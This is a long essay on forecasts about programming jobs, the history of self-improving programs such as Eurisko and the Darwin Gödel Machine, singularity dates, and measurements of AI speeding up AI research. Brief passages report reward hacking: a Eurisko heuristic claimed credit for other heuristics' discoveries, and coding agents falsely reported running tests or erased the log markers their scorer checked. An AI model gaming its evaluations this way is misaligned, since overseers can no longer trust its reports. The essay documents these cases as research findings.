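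The other figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire. Entry-level hiring had fallen 65 percent since 2019 at big technology companies and 75 percent at early-stage startups. Engineers' share of all hiring rose from 46 to 55 percent, but companies were hiring fewer people overall. If total hiring fell by more than about 16 percent, they hired fewer engineers too.

AI is one possible cause, and higher interest rates are another. Technology companies hired heavily in 2020 and 2021, when borrowing was almost free and people spent much of their time online. The US Federal Reserve then raised its main interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to above 5 percent in 2023. Higher rates hurt companies that spend now in the hope of profits much later, as most startups do. The big layoffs began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so AI coding tools can't have started the slump.

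SignalFire's figures can't separate these causes, because they all occurred between 2019 and 2026. The figures do weaken the explanation that entry-level hiring was returning to normal after the hiring boom. The boom came after 2019, so a return to normal would have brought hiring back to about its 2019 level, not 65 percent below it.

The Stanford comparison is more informative. Higher interest rates affect employers of both exposed and less exposed workers, so comparing the two groups removes some of the effect of rates. It doesn't remove all of it, because software companies employ many exposed workers and are also hurt more than most by high rates. The team's original 2025 study therefore also adjusted for shocks that hit a whole company, and the gap remained. The difference between age groups also points towards AI, although any hiring freeze hurts beginners most, because they don't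 yet have jobs to keep. The 19 percent covers all highly exposed occupations, not just programming, so it is not an estimate of how many junior programmers AI has displaced.

Based on these figures, AI is probably already reducing the hiring of beginners, adding to a slump that began for other reasons. The figures don't show that it has reduced the total number of people who make software.

### A dip or a turning point

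Lerner thinks the trouble is temporary. He calls it a "recession-less recession", in which companies with soaring profits budget as if times were hard because nobody knows how to plan around AI. He thinks jobs at large software companies may not come back soon, since 50 people or fewer can do many tasks that used to take 500. But he expects organisations of every size to replace mass-produced software with custom programs, and each organisation to need at least a part-time programmer to direct the AI agents. He compares this to spreadsheets, which let every small business do its own bookkeeping and left accountants with plenty of higher-level work.

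*We are all Product Engineers now* is also optimistic about the profession, and treats demand for software as practically unlimited over the next ten years. Its examples are dentists, schools and government departments, which have terrible websites because they can't afford better ones, and small businesses that run on "a spreadsheet and a group chat". These are good examples of customers who would buy more software at a lower price. The essay also cites developers' high pay, which is weaker evidence of unlimited demand. High pay shows that good developers were scarce at the old level of productivity, but not how much more software a dentist would order if the price fell by 90%, or whether the dentist would need a programmer to get it.

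The pessimistic reading is that demand for software will keep growing, but too slowly to preserve programmers' jobs. If programmers become ten times as productive, buyers have to want ten times as much software to keep the same number employed. In 2015 the economists Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs predicted a boom-and-bust cycle in which the supply of new code would outrun demand, according to Slashdot's *The Robots That Will Put Coders Out of Work*. This could happen because code doesn't wear out. A company that has the program it wanted may need only small changes for years, and agents may be able to make those too.

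Earlier tools also left programmers with analysis, testing and maintenance, so the occupation could grow even though the tools had taken over other tasks. The September essay assumes that agents will eventually take over review, maintenance and deployment too, leaving people to decide what to build and what counts as good. Those are real jobs, but it is hard to know how many people would hold them.

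The Stanford gap widened over another year, which slightly favors the pessimists, since companies had more time to learn how to plan around AI and still hired fewer beginners. Juniors used to become seniors by spending about a decade writing code from well-specified requests and having seniors correct it. If companies stop paying for that training, experienced programmers could become scarce and expensive even while beginners can't find work. A recovery in junior hiring would support Lerner's reading. A fall in the combined number of programmers and developers, counted the same way over several years, would be much stronger evidence against it than the decline in either category alone.

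Judged by employment figures, the forecasts about programmers' jobs made between the 1960s and 2004 did poorly. But those figures are a poor measure of how well the tools worked. The number of programmers rose after FORTRAN, which largely did what IBM promised, and also after CASE tools, which mostly disappointed their buyers. Yourdon's forecast, which also failed, didn't depend on any tool. A fall in employment would be just as hard to interpret, because jobs can disappear in a crash or move to another country without any change in how programmers work.

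## Early plans for machines that improve themselves

People designed every successor to FORTRAN, SQL and the CASE tools. Since 1950, a few researchers have proposed machines that would do this design work too, by changing their own programs. Such a machine must produce changes and judge which ones to keep, and the judging has usually been harder.

### Turing's child machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human being in a written conversation. He expected machines to play it fairly well by the end of the century, and guessed that this would take no more than a billion binary digits of storage, about half the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that sixty people could write that much in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper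 basket", which assumes that they worked every day.

Turing preferred to write a much simpler program that imitated a child's mind, and then educate it. A punishment signal from the teacher would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward would make it more likely to. These signals could only be part of the method, because each carries so little information. A poem of 1,000 letters contains up to about 4,700 binary digits of information, so a machine learning it from yes-or-no signals alone might need thousands of signals. Turing therefore wanted the teacher to give orders in a symbolic language too.

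The machine's habits would change as it learned, but people would improve its basic design. An experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could probably think of a fix. But he assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. If each machine needed even five years of schooling before anyone could judge it, an experimenter could try only ten designs in a row by 2000.

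By 2000 an ordinary home computer could store many billions of binary digits, but no program played Turing's imitation game well. Turing was right that the main problem would be programming. The language models that can now play the game are far larger than he guessed, but their makers followed roughly the approach he recommended. They wrote a fairly short program that learns from a vast amount of text, then trained the resulting model further with rewards.

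In 1951, Turing predicted that once machines learned to think, they "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

### Good's intelligence explosion

In 1965, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, gave a four-step argument for expecting this.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", as Good defined it.
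2. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
3. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

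The second step follows almost directly from the definition, although a machine that surpasses any one person might still be a worse designer than the thousands of people who built it together. The third step also requires an assumption about how fast the design work gets harder. Suppose an ultraintelligent machine takes two years to design a successor that works twice as fast, and each later machine also doubles the speed. If every redesign is equally hard, the next one takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series takes four years in total. If each redesign is twice as hard as the last, every one takes two years. If each is three times as hard as the last, they take two years, then three, then four and a half, so progress slows.

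Good had already described in 1962 how people might build the first such machine. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but humans had existed for only about a million of those years. Good inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine equal to a baby would cost many times more, and one equal to the baby Newton only slightly more than that. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

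This assumes that the abilities evolution took longest to reach are also the hardest to engineer. But computers could play draughts and prove theorems decades before any robot could move around as well as a lizard, so the order in which abilities evolved was a poor guide to the order in which machines acquired them.

Muehlhauser (2016), who looked up many early AI forecasts in their original context, found four dates in Good's writings.

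| Year | What Good forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, so between about 1972 and 1989 |
| 1962 | A machine that designs a better one, and explosive progress in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probably than not by the end of the century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take 10 years |

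The 1959 estimate applied only if the machine came within a hundred years, which Good considered more likely than not. He put the cost in 1962 at about $500 million, but thought it could be ten times higher or lower. His central date became fifteen years later between 1959 and 1970, so he expected a longer wait in 1970 than he had in 1959. Some of this shift may be because the 1959 estimate was for a useful artificial brain and the 1970 estimate was for an ultraintelligent machine, which is more advanced.

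In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers of the machine he had forecast.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who had worked on machine learning since the 1950s, put the feedback into equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). His model starts when people can afford enough human-level machines to equal the whole community of computer scientists. It has two variables: *c*, the size of the community, including machines, and *x*, the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start.

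    dc/dt = R x
    d(ln x)/dt = A c

In the first equation, the community grows each year by the amount spent on machines, *R*, times what the money buys. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size would double the power per dollar every four years, roughly as people were then doing. Together the equations give:

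    dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Growth here depends on the square of *c*. Once the community is large, doubling it makes it grow about four times as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Solving the equation for *R* = 0.1, where each year's budget is a tenth of what the first set of machines would cost, gives these times.

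| Size of the community | Years from the start |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.3 |
| 4 times | 8.1 |
| 8 times | 9.6 |
| 16 times | 10.3 |
| 100 times | 10.9 |

The size becomes infinite after about 11 years. The budget has surprisingly little effect on when this happens. With ten times the money, it happens after about four and a half years, and with a tenth of the money, after about 21.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion then, but only $100 million forty years later. A budget of $10 million a year would then lead to the infinity point in about 2036. He didn't expect anything to become infinite, and wrote that such a result usually means the equations have stopped being valid. But he thought a hundredfold increase was very likely and could bring as much new science in one year as the previous century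 had.

The software had to exist first, and Solomonoff thought it needed a general theory of problem solving, which might take anywhere from 1 to 50 years to develop. The date was therefore much less certain than it looks from the equations.

Solomonoff also assumed that research never gets harder. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to Solomonoff's second equation, that increase should have cut the doubling time to less than three months. Allowing for the growing difficulty of research delays the infinity point but doesn't remove it. Chips improved more than a millionfold while the work got 18 times harder, so if that relationship continued, cheaper machine researchers would more than offset the added difficulty.

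Physical delays are a bigger problem for the model, in which new ideas make computing cheaper immediately. If a factory needs two years to bring a new chip into production, the price of computing can't halve every month, however many machines are working on the next design. Solomonoff also admitted that the continued fall in costs depended on technologies nobody had discovered yet, for which he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

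### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat of Stanford University had already written a program that worked on its own methods, though Solomonoff noted that Lenat had not been able to get it to devise good ones. Lenat's first program of this kind, AM (for Automated Mathematician), started in the mid-1970s with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking for examples of a new concept and making a concept more general if it had few examples.

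AM used heuristics to change the short pieces of Lisp code that defined its concepts, and other heuristics to judge whether the results were interesting. It arrived at numbers, addition, multiplication and primes, and at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. After about 200 discoveries, it began to produce concepts like numbers that are both odd and even. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent.

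Lenat thought AM's heuristics suited sets but not arithmetic, which AM had moved on to. He therefore stored Eurisko's heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so that heuristics could change heuristics. *EURISKO* (1983) gives an example. One rule had worked many times, so Eurisko followed another rule and generalized it, making a copy that required only one of the original's conditions to hold instead of all of them. Eurisko considered the copy much more often but found that it applied no more often. It deleted the copy and wrote several new rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as never replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. It kept that rule and a variant of another.

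Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the rules and a conventional fleet of about twenty large ships. Eurisko changed the fleet, simulated battles between versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. This took 1,300 hours of computing and, according to Johnson, about 10,000 battles.

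Eurisko's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle at the 1981 national tournament, the opponent sank fifty of them but lost all twenty of its own. The fleet won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, but Eurisko won again with a new fleet of fast, unarmoured ships. The organisers then asked Lenat not to come back.

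Lenat divided the credit for the win 60/40 between himself and Eurisko, and thought neither could have won alone. Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs, but after every twelve hours or so of computing, Lenat deleted heuristics he considered wrong and rewarded those he liked. The percentages are his impression, and he didn't explain how he arrived at them.

The game also provided an unusually reliable test of Eurisko's designs, because any simulation that followed the rules of Traveller was accurate by definition. Under those rules, a hit on the crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat acknowledged that most of the findings were loopholes of this kind, of little use to a real navy.

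Judging heuristics was harder, because Eurisko did it with a number called Worth, which the heuristics themselves could affect. One new heuristic quickly rose to a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat eventually found that it waited for other heuristics to make valuable discoveries and then added its own name to the list of discoverers. The program could have modified any safeguard he wrote, so he moved part of the program into protected code that the rest could not change.

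Lenat had also hoped that Eurisko would improve the code that controlled what it did next, but its changes to that code "always resulted in bugs". It occasionally improved smaller parts of itself, for example by replacing a slow equality test with a faster one where both gave the same answer, but most of its changes to those parts were useless or harmful.

### Why the discoveries dried up

Lenat and Brown concluded in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM had depended heavily on how it represented its concepts. Lisp is closely related to mathematics, and many useful mathematical ideas can be written in a line or two of Lisp. A small change to such a definition therefore often produces another meaningful idea. For example, AM could take the code for "a set whose members are all sets", replace "set" with "list", and get a sensible new concept.

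As AM built on its discoveries, its definitions grew to half a page, and small changes mostly produced nonsense. Changing heuristics worked even less well, since some had conditions or actions longer than a page of code. Lenat spent years breaking them into small pieces with specific purposes, and reduced the average piece from 60 lines to 3. Changes then produced useful heuristics again, but the system needed a new type of piece for roughly every seven of them. In elementary mathematics, 500 hours of running produced 11 valuable heuristics, none of them both powerful and specific to the subject.

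If this explanation is right, Eurisko could improve its rules only while its notation suited the subject, and finding that notation was mostly a person's work. The explanation fits what happened, but Lenat formed it afterwards and admitted that his argument was circular until someone tested it in new fields. Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) recorded the disappointment that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

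For decades other researchers couldn't rerun AM or Eurisko. In November 2023 a programmer known as White_Flame described finding the source code for both in a public archive of Stanford's old files (*Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*). seveno4 has since published a version of Eurisko that runs on modern computers. Lenat had moved on in 1984 to Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge by hand.

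### Proof as the judge

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. It could rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change would help. One part of its program does the machine's ordinary work, and another searches for these proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, what is known about the environment, and the machine's utility, a measure of how well it is doing.

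The machine switches to a new program only after proving that switching now gives a higher expected utility than continuing to search, which might turn up an even better program. The new program may also replace the proof searcher, so the machine can improve the way it looks for improvements.

Suppose such a machine looks up orders for a mail-order firm by reading through a list of a million. If the list is sorted, the machine can instead start in the middle and discard half of what remains at each step, which takes at most 20 steps. It is easy to prove that this method finds the same orders, but much harder to prove that switching to it raises expected utility. That proof has to cover how often customers will ask, how long it takes to keep the list sorted, and whether the machine would do better to spend its time looking for another improvement. No such proof exists if the axioms don't settle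 these questions.

The proof search also faces the explosion of possibilities that held back deductive synthesis. Theorem provers have become far stronger since 2003, but even a perfect one can't supply missing axioms. Nobody has a formal description of what makes one language model more useful than another, so there is no basis for proving that a change would help. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine would also have to pass up some helpful changes. Its guarantee also depends on the axioms being correct. If they describe the firm's customers wrongly, the machine can prove that a harmful change is an improvement.

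### Tests instead of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, replaces the proof with a test. It starts with a coding agent made up of a language model and a Python program that gives the model instructions and tools. The system then repeats three steps.

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
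2. A language model looks at a task the agent failed and suggests an improvement, and the agent edits its own Python code to add it.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a set of real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark, up from 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Among other changes, the new agents had better tools for editing files, and some tried several solutions and chose between them.

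Two comparisons indicate that self-improvement contributed to the gain, but that keeping old versions to return to mattered more. When the first agent made all the changes, so that better coding could not lead to better changes, the SWE-bench score reached about 39 percent. When the system kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, the score reached about 23 percent.

The language model itself never changed, which limited what the system could achieve. In May 2025, the month the paper appeared, Anthropic reported that its new model Claude Sonnet 4 solved 72.7 percent of a larger set of SWE-bench problems with only two simple tools, much like those of the first agent. Replacing the model improved performance more than 80 rounds of rewriting the code around it did. A single run on SWE-bench also took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

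Testing has the same weakness that Lenat had found in Eurisko. Some agents falsely reported that they had run tests, so the researchers asked the system to fix this and scored it with a function that looked for certain markers in the agents' logs. One agent removed the markers and got a perfect score without solving the problem. Lenat's remedy of protecting the code is not enough here, because an agent may still be able to alter the evidence that a protected scoring function uses.

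A high score may also be a poor predictor of whether an agent will produce good successors. Schmidhuber and colleagues addressed this in October 2025 with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. It outperformed the earlier method with less computing. Its best agent, running on GPT-5, matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark.

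In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people had written the procedure that suggests what to improve, and it stayed fixed. *Hyperagents*, a 2026 paper by Zhang and another group of colleagues, made that procedure part of the code the system can edit. The system added a memory of earlier attempts and a way to track its own performance, and some of these improvements carried over from one kind of task to another. But people still chose the tasks and decided how to score them.

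## Singularity and seed-AI dates given between 1993 and 2010

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived "before 2005 or after 2030". He named the years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for three decades, and the deadline in a forecast of "within thirty years" moves forward each time someone repeats it.

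Good and Solomonoff had already put dates on an intelligence explosion. Six others gave dates around the same time as Vinge or later. They were the Carnegie Mellon University roboticist Hans Moravec, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg. Yudkowsky was 17 when he put his essay *Staring into the Singularity* online in 1996, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to build a seed AI. Goertzel ran AI companies, and Legg would soon co-found DeepMind.

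| Forecast | Event | Date | Basis | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | A brain's computing power for $10 million, then for $1,000; robots with human intelligence common | Before 2010; by 2030; about 2038 | Hardware prices | Partly met: the hardware came early, the robots are open |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Hardware trend | Open |
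| Yudkowsky, 1996 essay | Computers match the brain's raw power, and AI equals human researchers | 2021 | Hardware trend | Partly met: the hardware existed, the AI did not |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superintelligence | By about 2033 | Hardware prices and progress in neuroscience | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | A brain's computing power in cheap machines; humanlike robots | 2020s; about 2040 | Hardware prices | Partly met: the hardware came, the robots are open |
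| Kurzweil, 1999 | A $1,000 computer equal to a brain; machines that pass valid Turing tests | About 2020; 2029 | Hardware prices and brain scanning | First missed, second open |
| Yudkowsky, about 2001 | His team's final-stage AI surpasses people | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | A plan for seed AI | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | Hardware prices | Open |
| Goertzel, 2006 | The singularity, if people really try | About 2016 | His own design for an AI | Missed |
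| Legg, about 2009 | Roughly human-level AI | Most likely 2025, on average 2028 | Hardware trend and his view of progress in algorithms | Open |

Yudkowsky and Goertzel made the forecasts that most clearly failed. Both hoped to build the AI themselves and expected it to take about ten years. Goertzel's forecast depended on sufficient effort, so he could argue that nobody tried hard enough. People who relied on hardware trends mostly gave dates thirty years or more ahead, and most of those dates haven't arrived yet. Vinge deserves credit for starting his range at 2005, since many people in the field had expected such machines much earlier.

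Several of the open forecasts were also more cautious than the table shows. Bostrom later put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at below 50 percent. Legg's 90 percent range for human-level AI ran from 2018 to 2036. He also predicted that when it arrived, sceptics would deny that it had.

Whether Kurzweil's 2029 forecast has been met depends partly on how long the Turing test lasts. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people who chatted for five minutes with GPT-4.5 and with a human picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time. But the rules of Kurzweil's bet on the forecast with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor call for two-hour interviews.

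### From a brain to a year

Most of these dates came from much the same calculation. Forecasters estimated how many operations a brain performs per second, assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper at the same rate, and calculated the year when that many operations per second would become affordable.

In 1998 Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written vision programs that did a similar job.

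1. The retina reports on about a million small patches of an image, about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement in one patch. Matching the retina therefore takes about a billion instructions per second.
2. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it would take about 100 trillion instructions per second to match it.
3. If a $1,000 computer in 1998 ran a billion instructions per second, which is roughly right, computing had to become 100,000 times cheaper. That takes between 16 and 17 doublings of what a dollar buys.

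Kurzweil counted connections instead, multiplying 100 billion nerve cells by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. This gave 20,000 trillion calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. The table shows when a $1,000 computer would reach each figure, starting from the same computer in 1998.

| Power per dollar doubles every | Moravec's brain | Kurzweil's brain |
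|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2015 | 2022 |
| 18 months | 2023 | 2034 |
| 24 months | 2031 | 2046 |

A 200-fold disagreement about the brain's computing power moves the date by only 8 to 15 years, which makes the method look more reliable than the estimates it uses. The doubling time matters more. Kurzweil (2001) assumed a short one and held that the rate of exponential growth was itself growing exponentially, so that the 21st century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

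Kurzweil got his 2045 date for the singularity by extending the same trend. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he used a lower figure of 10,000 trillion calculations per second for one brain and multiplied it by ten billion people. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on computers, the machines built in one year would have a billion times the power of all human brains combined. This estimate covers computing capacity but not what the machines could do with it.

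Moravec's hardware forecasts were good. In 1988 he estimated the brain's computing power at 10 trillion operations per second. Virginia Tech reached that speed in 2003 by linking 1,100 Apple computers, for about $5 million. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a $1,600 graphics card that could do about 80 trillion operations per second, close to Moravec's 1998 estimate for the brain. Kurzweil's forecast of a $1,000 computer as powerful as the brain by 2020 failed. The best hardware at that price was too slow by a factor of several hundred, if each calculation in his forecast is counted as one ordinary arithmetic operation.

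### What the calculation left out

Nobody could make that graphics card think like a person. Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to run a finished mind, but a language model must first be trained. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 20 trillion trillion operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. A computer matching Moravec's estimate for the human brain would need more than 6,000 years to perform that many operations.

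OpenAI trained the model in months because it could pay for thousands of chips, and the forecasters said little about how much anyone would pay. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. That is 100,000 times the price of a $1,000 computer, and if prices halve every 18 months, they take 25 years to fall that far. So a forecaster who was exactly right about the brain and prices could still be wrong by 25 years after misjudging budgets. Budgets have kept growing. Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

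Researchers also had to discover how to train such a system. Moravec justified leaving this out by arguing that AI programs had tended to improve as fast as researchers got better hardware. He was partly right. The neural networks that began to beat other methods at recognising images in 2012 used techniques mostly known since the 1980s, and much of what had been missing was fast chips and data. But Kurzweil and Bostrom expected much of the software to come from studying the brain, whereas the language models of the 2020s learned from text.

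Yudkowsky came to reject this kind of calculation. He argued in 2021 that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how fast knowledge of algorithms grows, and how much computing power a given state of knowledge requires. Only the first can be read off a graph, and the forecast is unreliable if either of the others is unknown.

Vinge, more careful than most, expected the software to involve "lots of false starts", so he thought self-aware machines would come only after hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. He also reported that participants at a 1992 workshop disagreed about how close computers were to the brain's computing power. Most accepted Moravec's view that computers would match it in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand, and another thought they might be ten billion times too slow.

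Vinge also wrote that if the singularity was not going to happen, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) added that software could also limit progress, because its effectiveness might grow only with the logarithm of the hardware's. Each tenfold increase in computer speed would then add the same fixed amount to the software's effectiveness.

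Something like this happened with language models, whose test scores often rise by similar steps each time developers multiply the computing power used in training. Progress continued because companies were willing to keep multiplying that computing power. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) kept to the 1993 schedule and judged that hardware was still improving as Moravec had projected.

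### Yudkowsky's halving doubling times

In his 1996 essay, Yudkowsky used the hardware trend for the starting date and then asked what would happen once computers did the research that makes computers faster. He argued that computing speed doubles every two years because each doubling takes researchers two years of work. If the researchers are programs, they speed up along with the computers they run on. Papworth (2005) copied the essay's opening lines onto a blog in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*.

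Once AI equals human researchers, the doublings therefore take two years, then one year, then six months. Ten doublings make the researchers 1,024 times as fast, and an infinite number takes four years in total, as with Good's ultraintelligent machines. The essay gave 2021 as the year when computers would match the brain. Taken literally, it implied that computing speed would become infinite in 2025.

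Papworth compared this with an old joke that Elvis impersonators were multiplying so fast that they would make up a third of the world's population by 2019. The comparison is a little unfair, because Yudkowsky at least gave a reason for the growth to continue.

The economist Robin Hanson had made a better objection before the essay was announced. When Yudkowsky posted the argument to a mailing list, Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not the same as smartness and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for the doublings. The series works only if chip design requires nothing but thinking, so it leaves out physical delays, as Solomonoff's model did.

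### The argument over Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky (1996) proposed an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible. By 2001 he had a programme for doing so. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he described a broader strategy to fall back on if seed AI proved "less tractable than expected". The Singularity Institute's best guess at about that time was that its AI would surpass people in 2008 or 2010, but it said this guess depended heavily on funding.

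Yudkowsky soon changed his mind about many things, including whether a smarter machine would automatically be benevolent. He later declared on his website that everything he had written in 2002 or earlier was completely obsolete.

In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, brought up Yudkowsky's old forecasts. Yudkowsky was by then warning that AI would almost certainly kill everyone, and Garfinkel thought many people were adopting this view because they trusted Yudkowsky. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) to wipe out humanity by about 2010, and later expected his own small team to build a transformative AI by about the same date. Garfinkel took these and other examples as evidence of a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

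Some readers replied that this was like holding a bad school essay against somebody. Garfinkel answered that people don't usually found an organisation around a school essay and spend years of their working lives on it. Others objected to his choice of examples, and he agreed that he should have explained it better. He had used the first ones that came to mind after reading old mailing lists, and had himself called them cherry-picked. He also conceded that he had not adequately supported his conclusion about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky.

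Another critic argued that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, which other people avoid by never making large claims. On this view, Yudkowsky's early arguments about the dangers of AI matter far more than his dates. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was original but thought the reliability of his probabilities was a separate question.

Garfinkel was right to separate the two, and reliability is the one that matters for judging a date or a probability. Nobody should present a disowned forecast as its author's current view, but it still belongs in any count of how such forecasts turned out. But a handful of examples chosen because they were memorable can't show how often Yudkowsky was wrong, or whether he was wrong more often than other forecasters at the time.

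### How much AI speeds up AI research

As of 2026, Vinge's limit of 2030 is four years away. Whether forecasts like his come true depends a good deal on whether AI speeds up AI research, as he and Yudkowsky expected. People have begun to measure whether it does.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in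 late 2025.

METR measured progress with an index that combines many benchmarks, and its estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results.

| Way of estimating | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
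| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR saw that evidence before reaching its conclusions, which gives them some weight, but much of the evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

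Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubled pace of progress implies for researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. A simple version of the calculation assumes that 40 percent of the earlier progress came from more training compute and 60 percent from better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the total from 100 to 200 means raising the contribution of methods from 60 to 160, or 2.7 times as much.

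Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work gets faster, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the work, so a 2.7-fold improvement requires about 7 times as much work. Cotra's range was 4 to 9 times, which she raised to perhaps 10 because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times.

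These numbers depend heavily on METR's estimate. If Anthropic's pace has risen by a factor of only 1.4, the simple calculation gives 2.8 times as much work instead of 7.

In Yudkowsky's series, researchers who work ten times as fast make progress ten times as fast. If Cotra is right, the same speed-up only doubles the pace of progress, largely because thinking is one input among several, as Hanson's objection suggested. A weaker feedback loop can still produce runaway progress. Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that period.

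This time some forecasters were too cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

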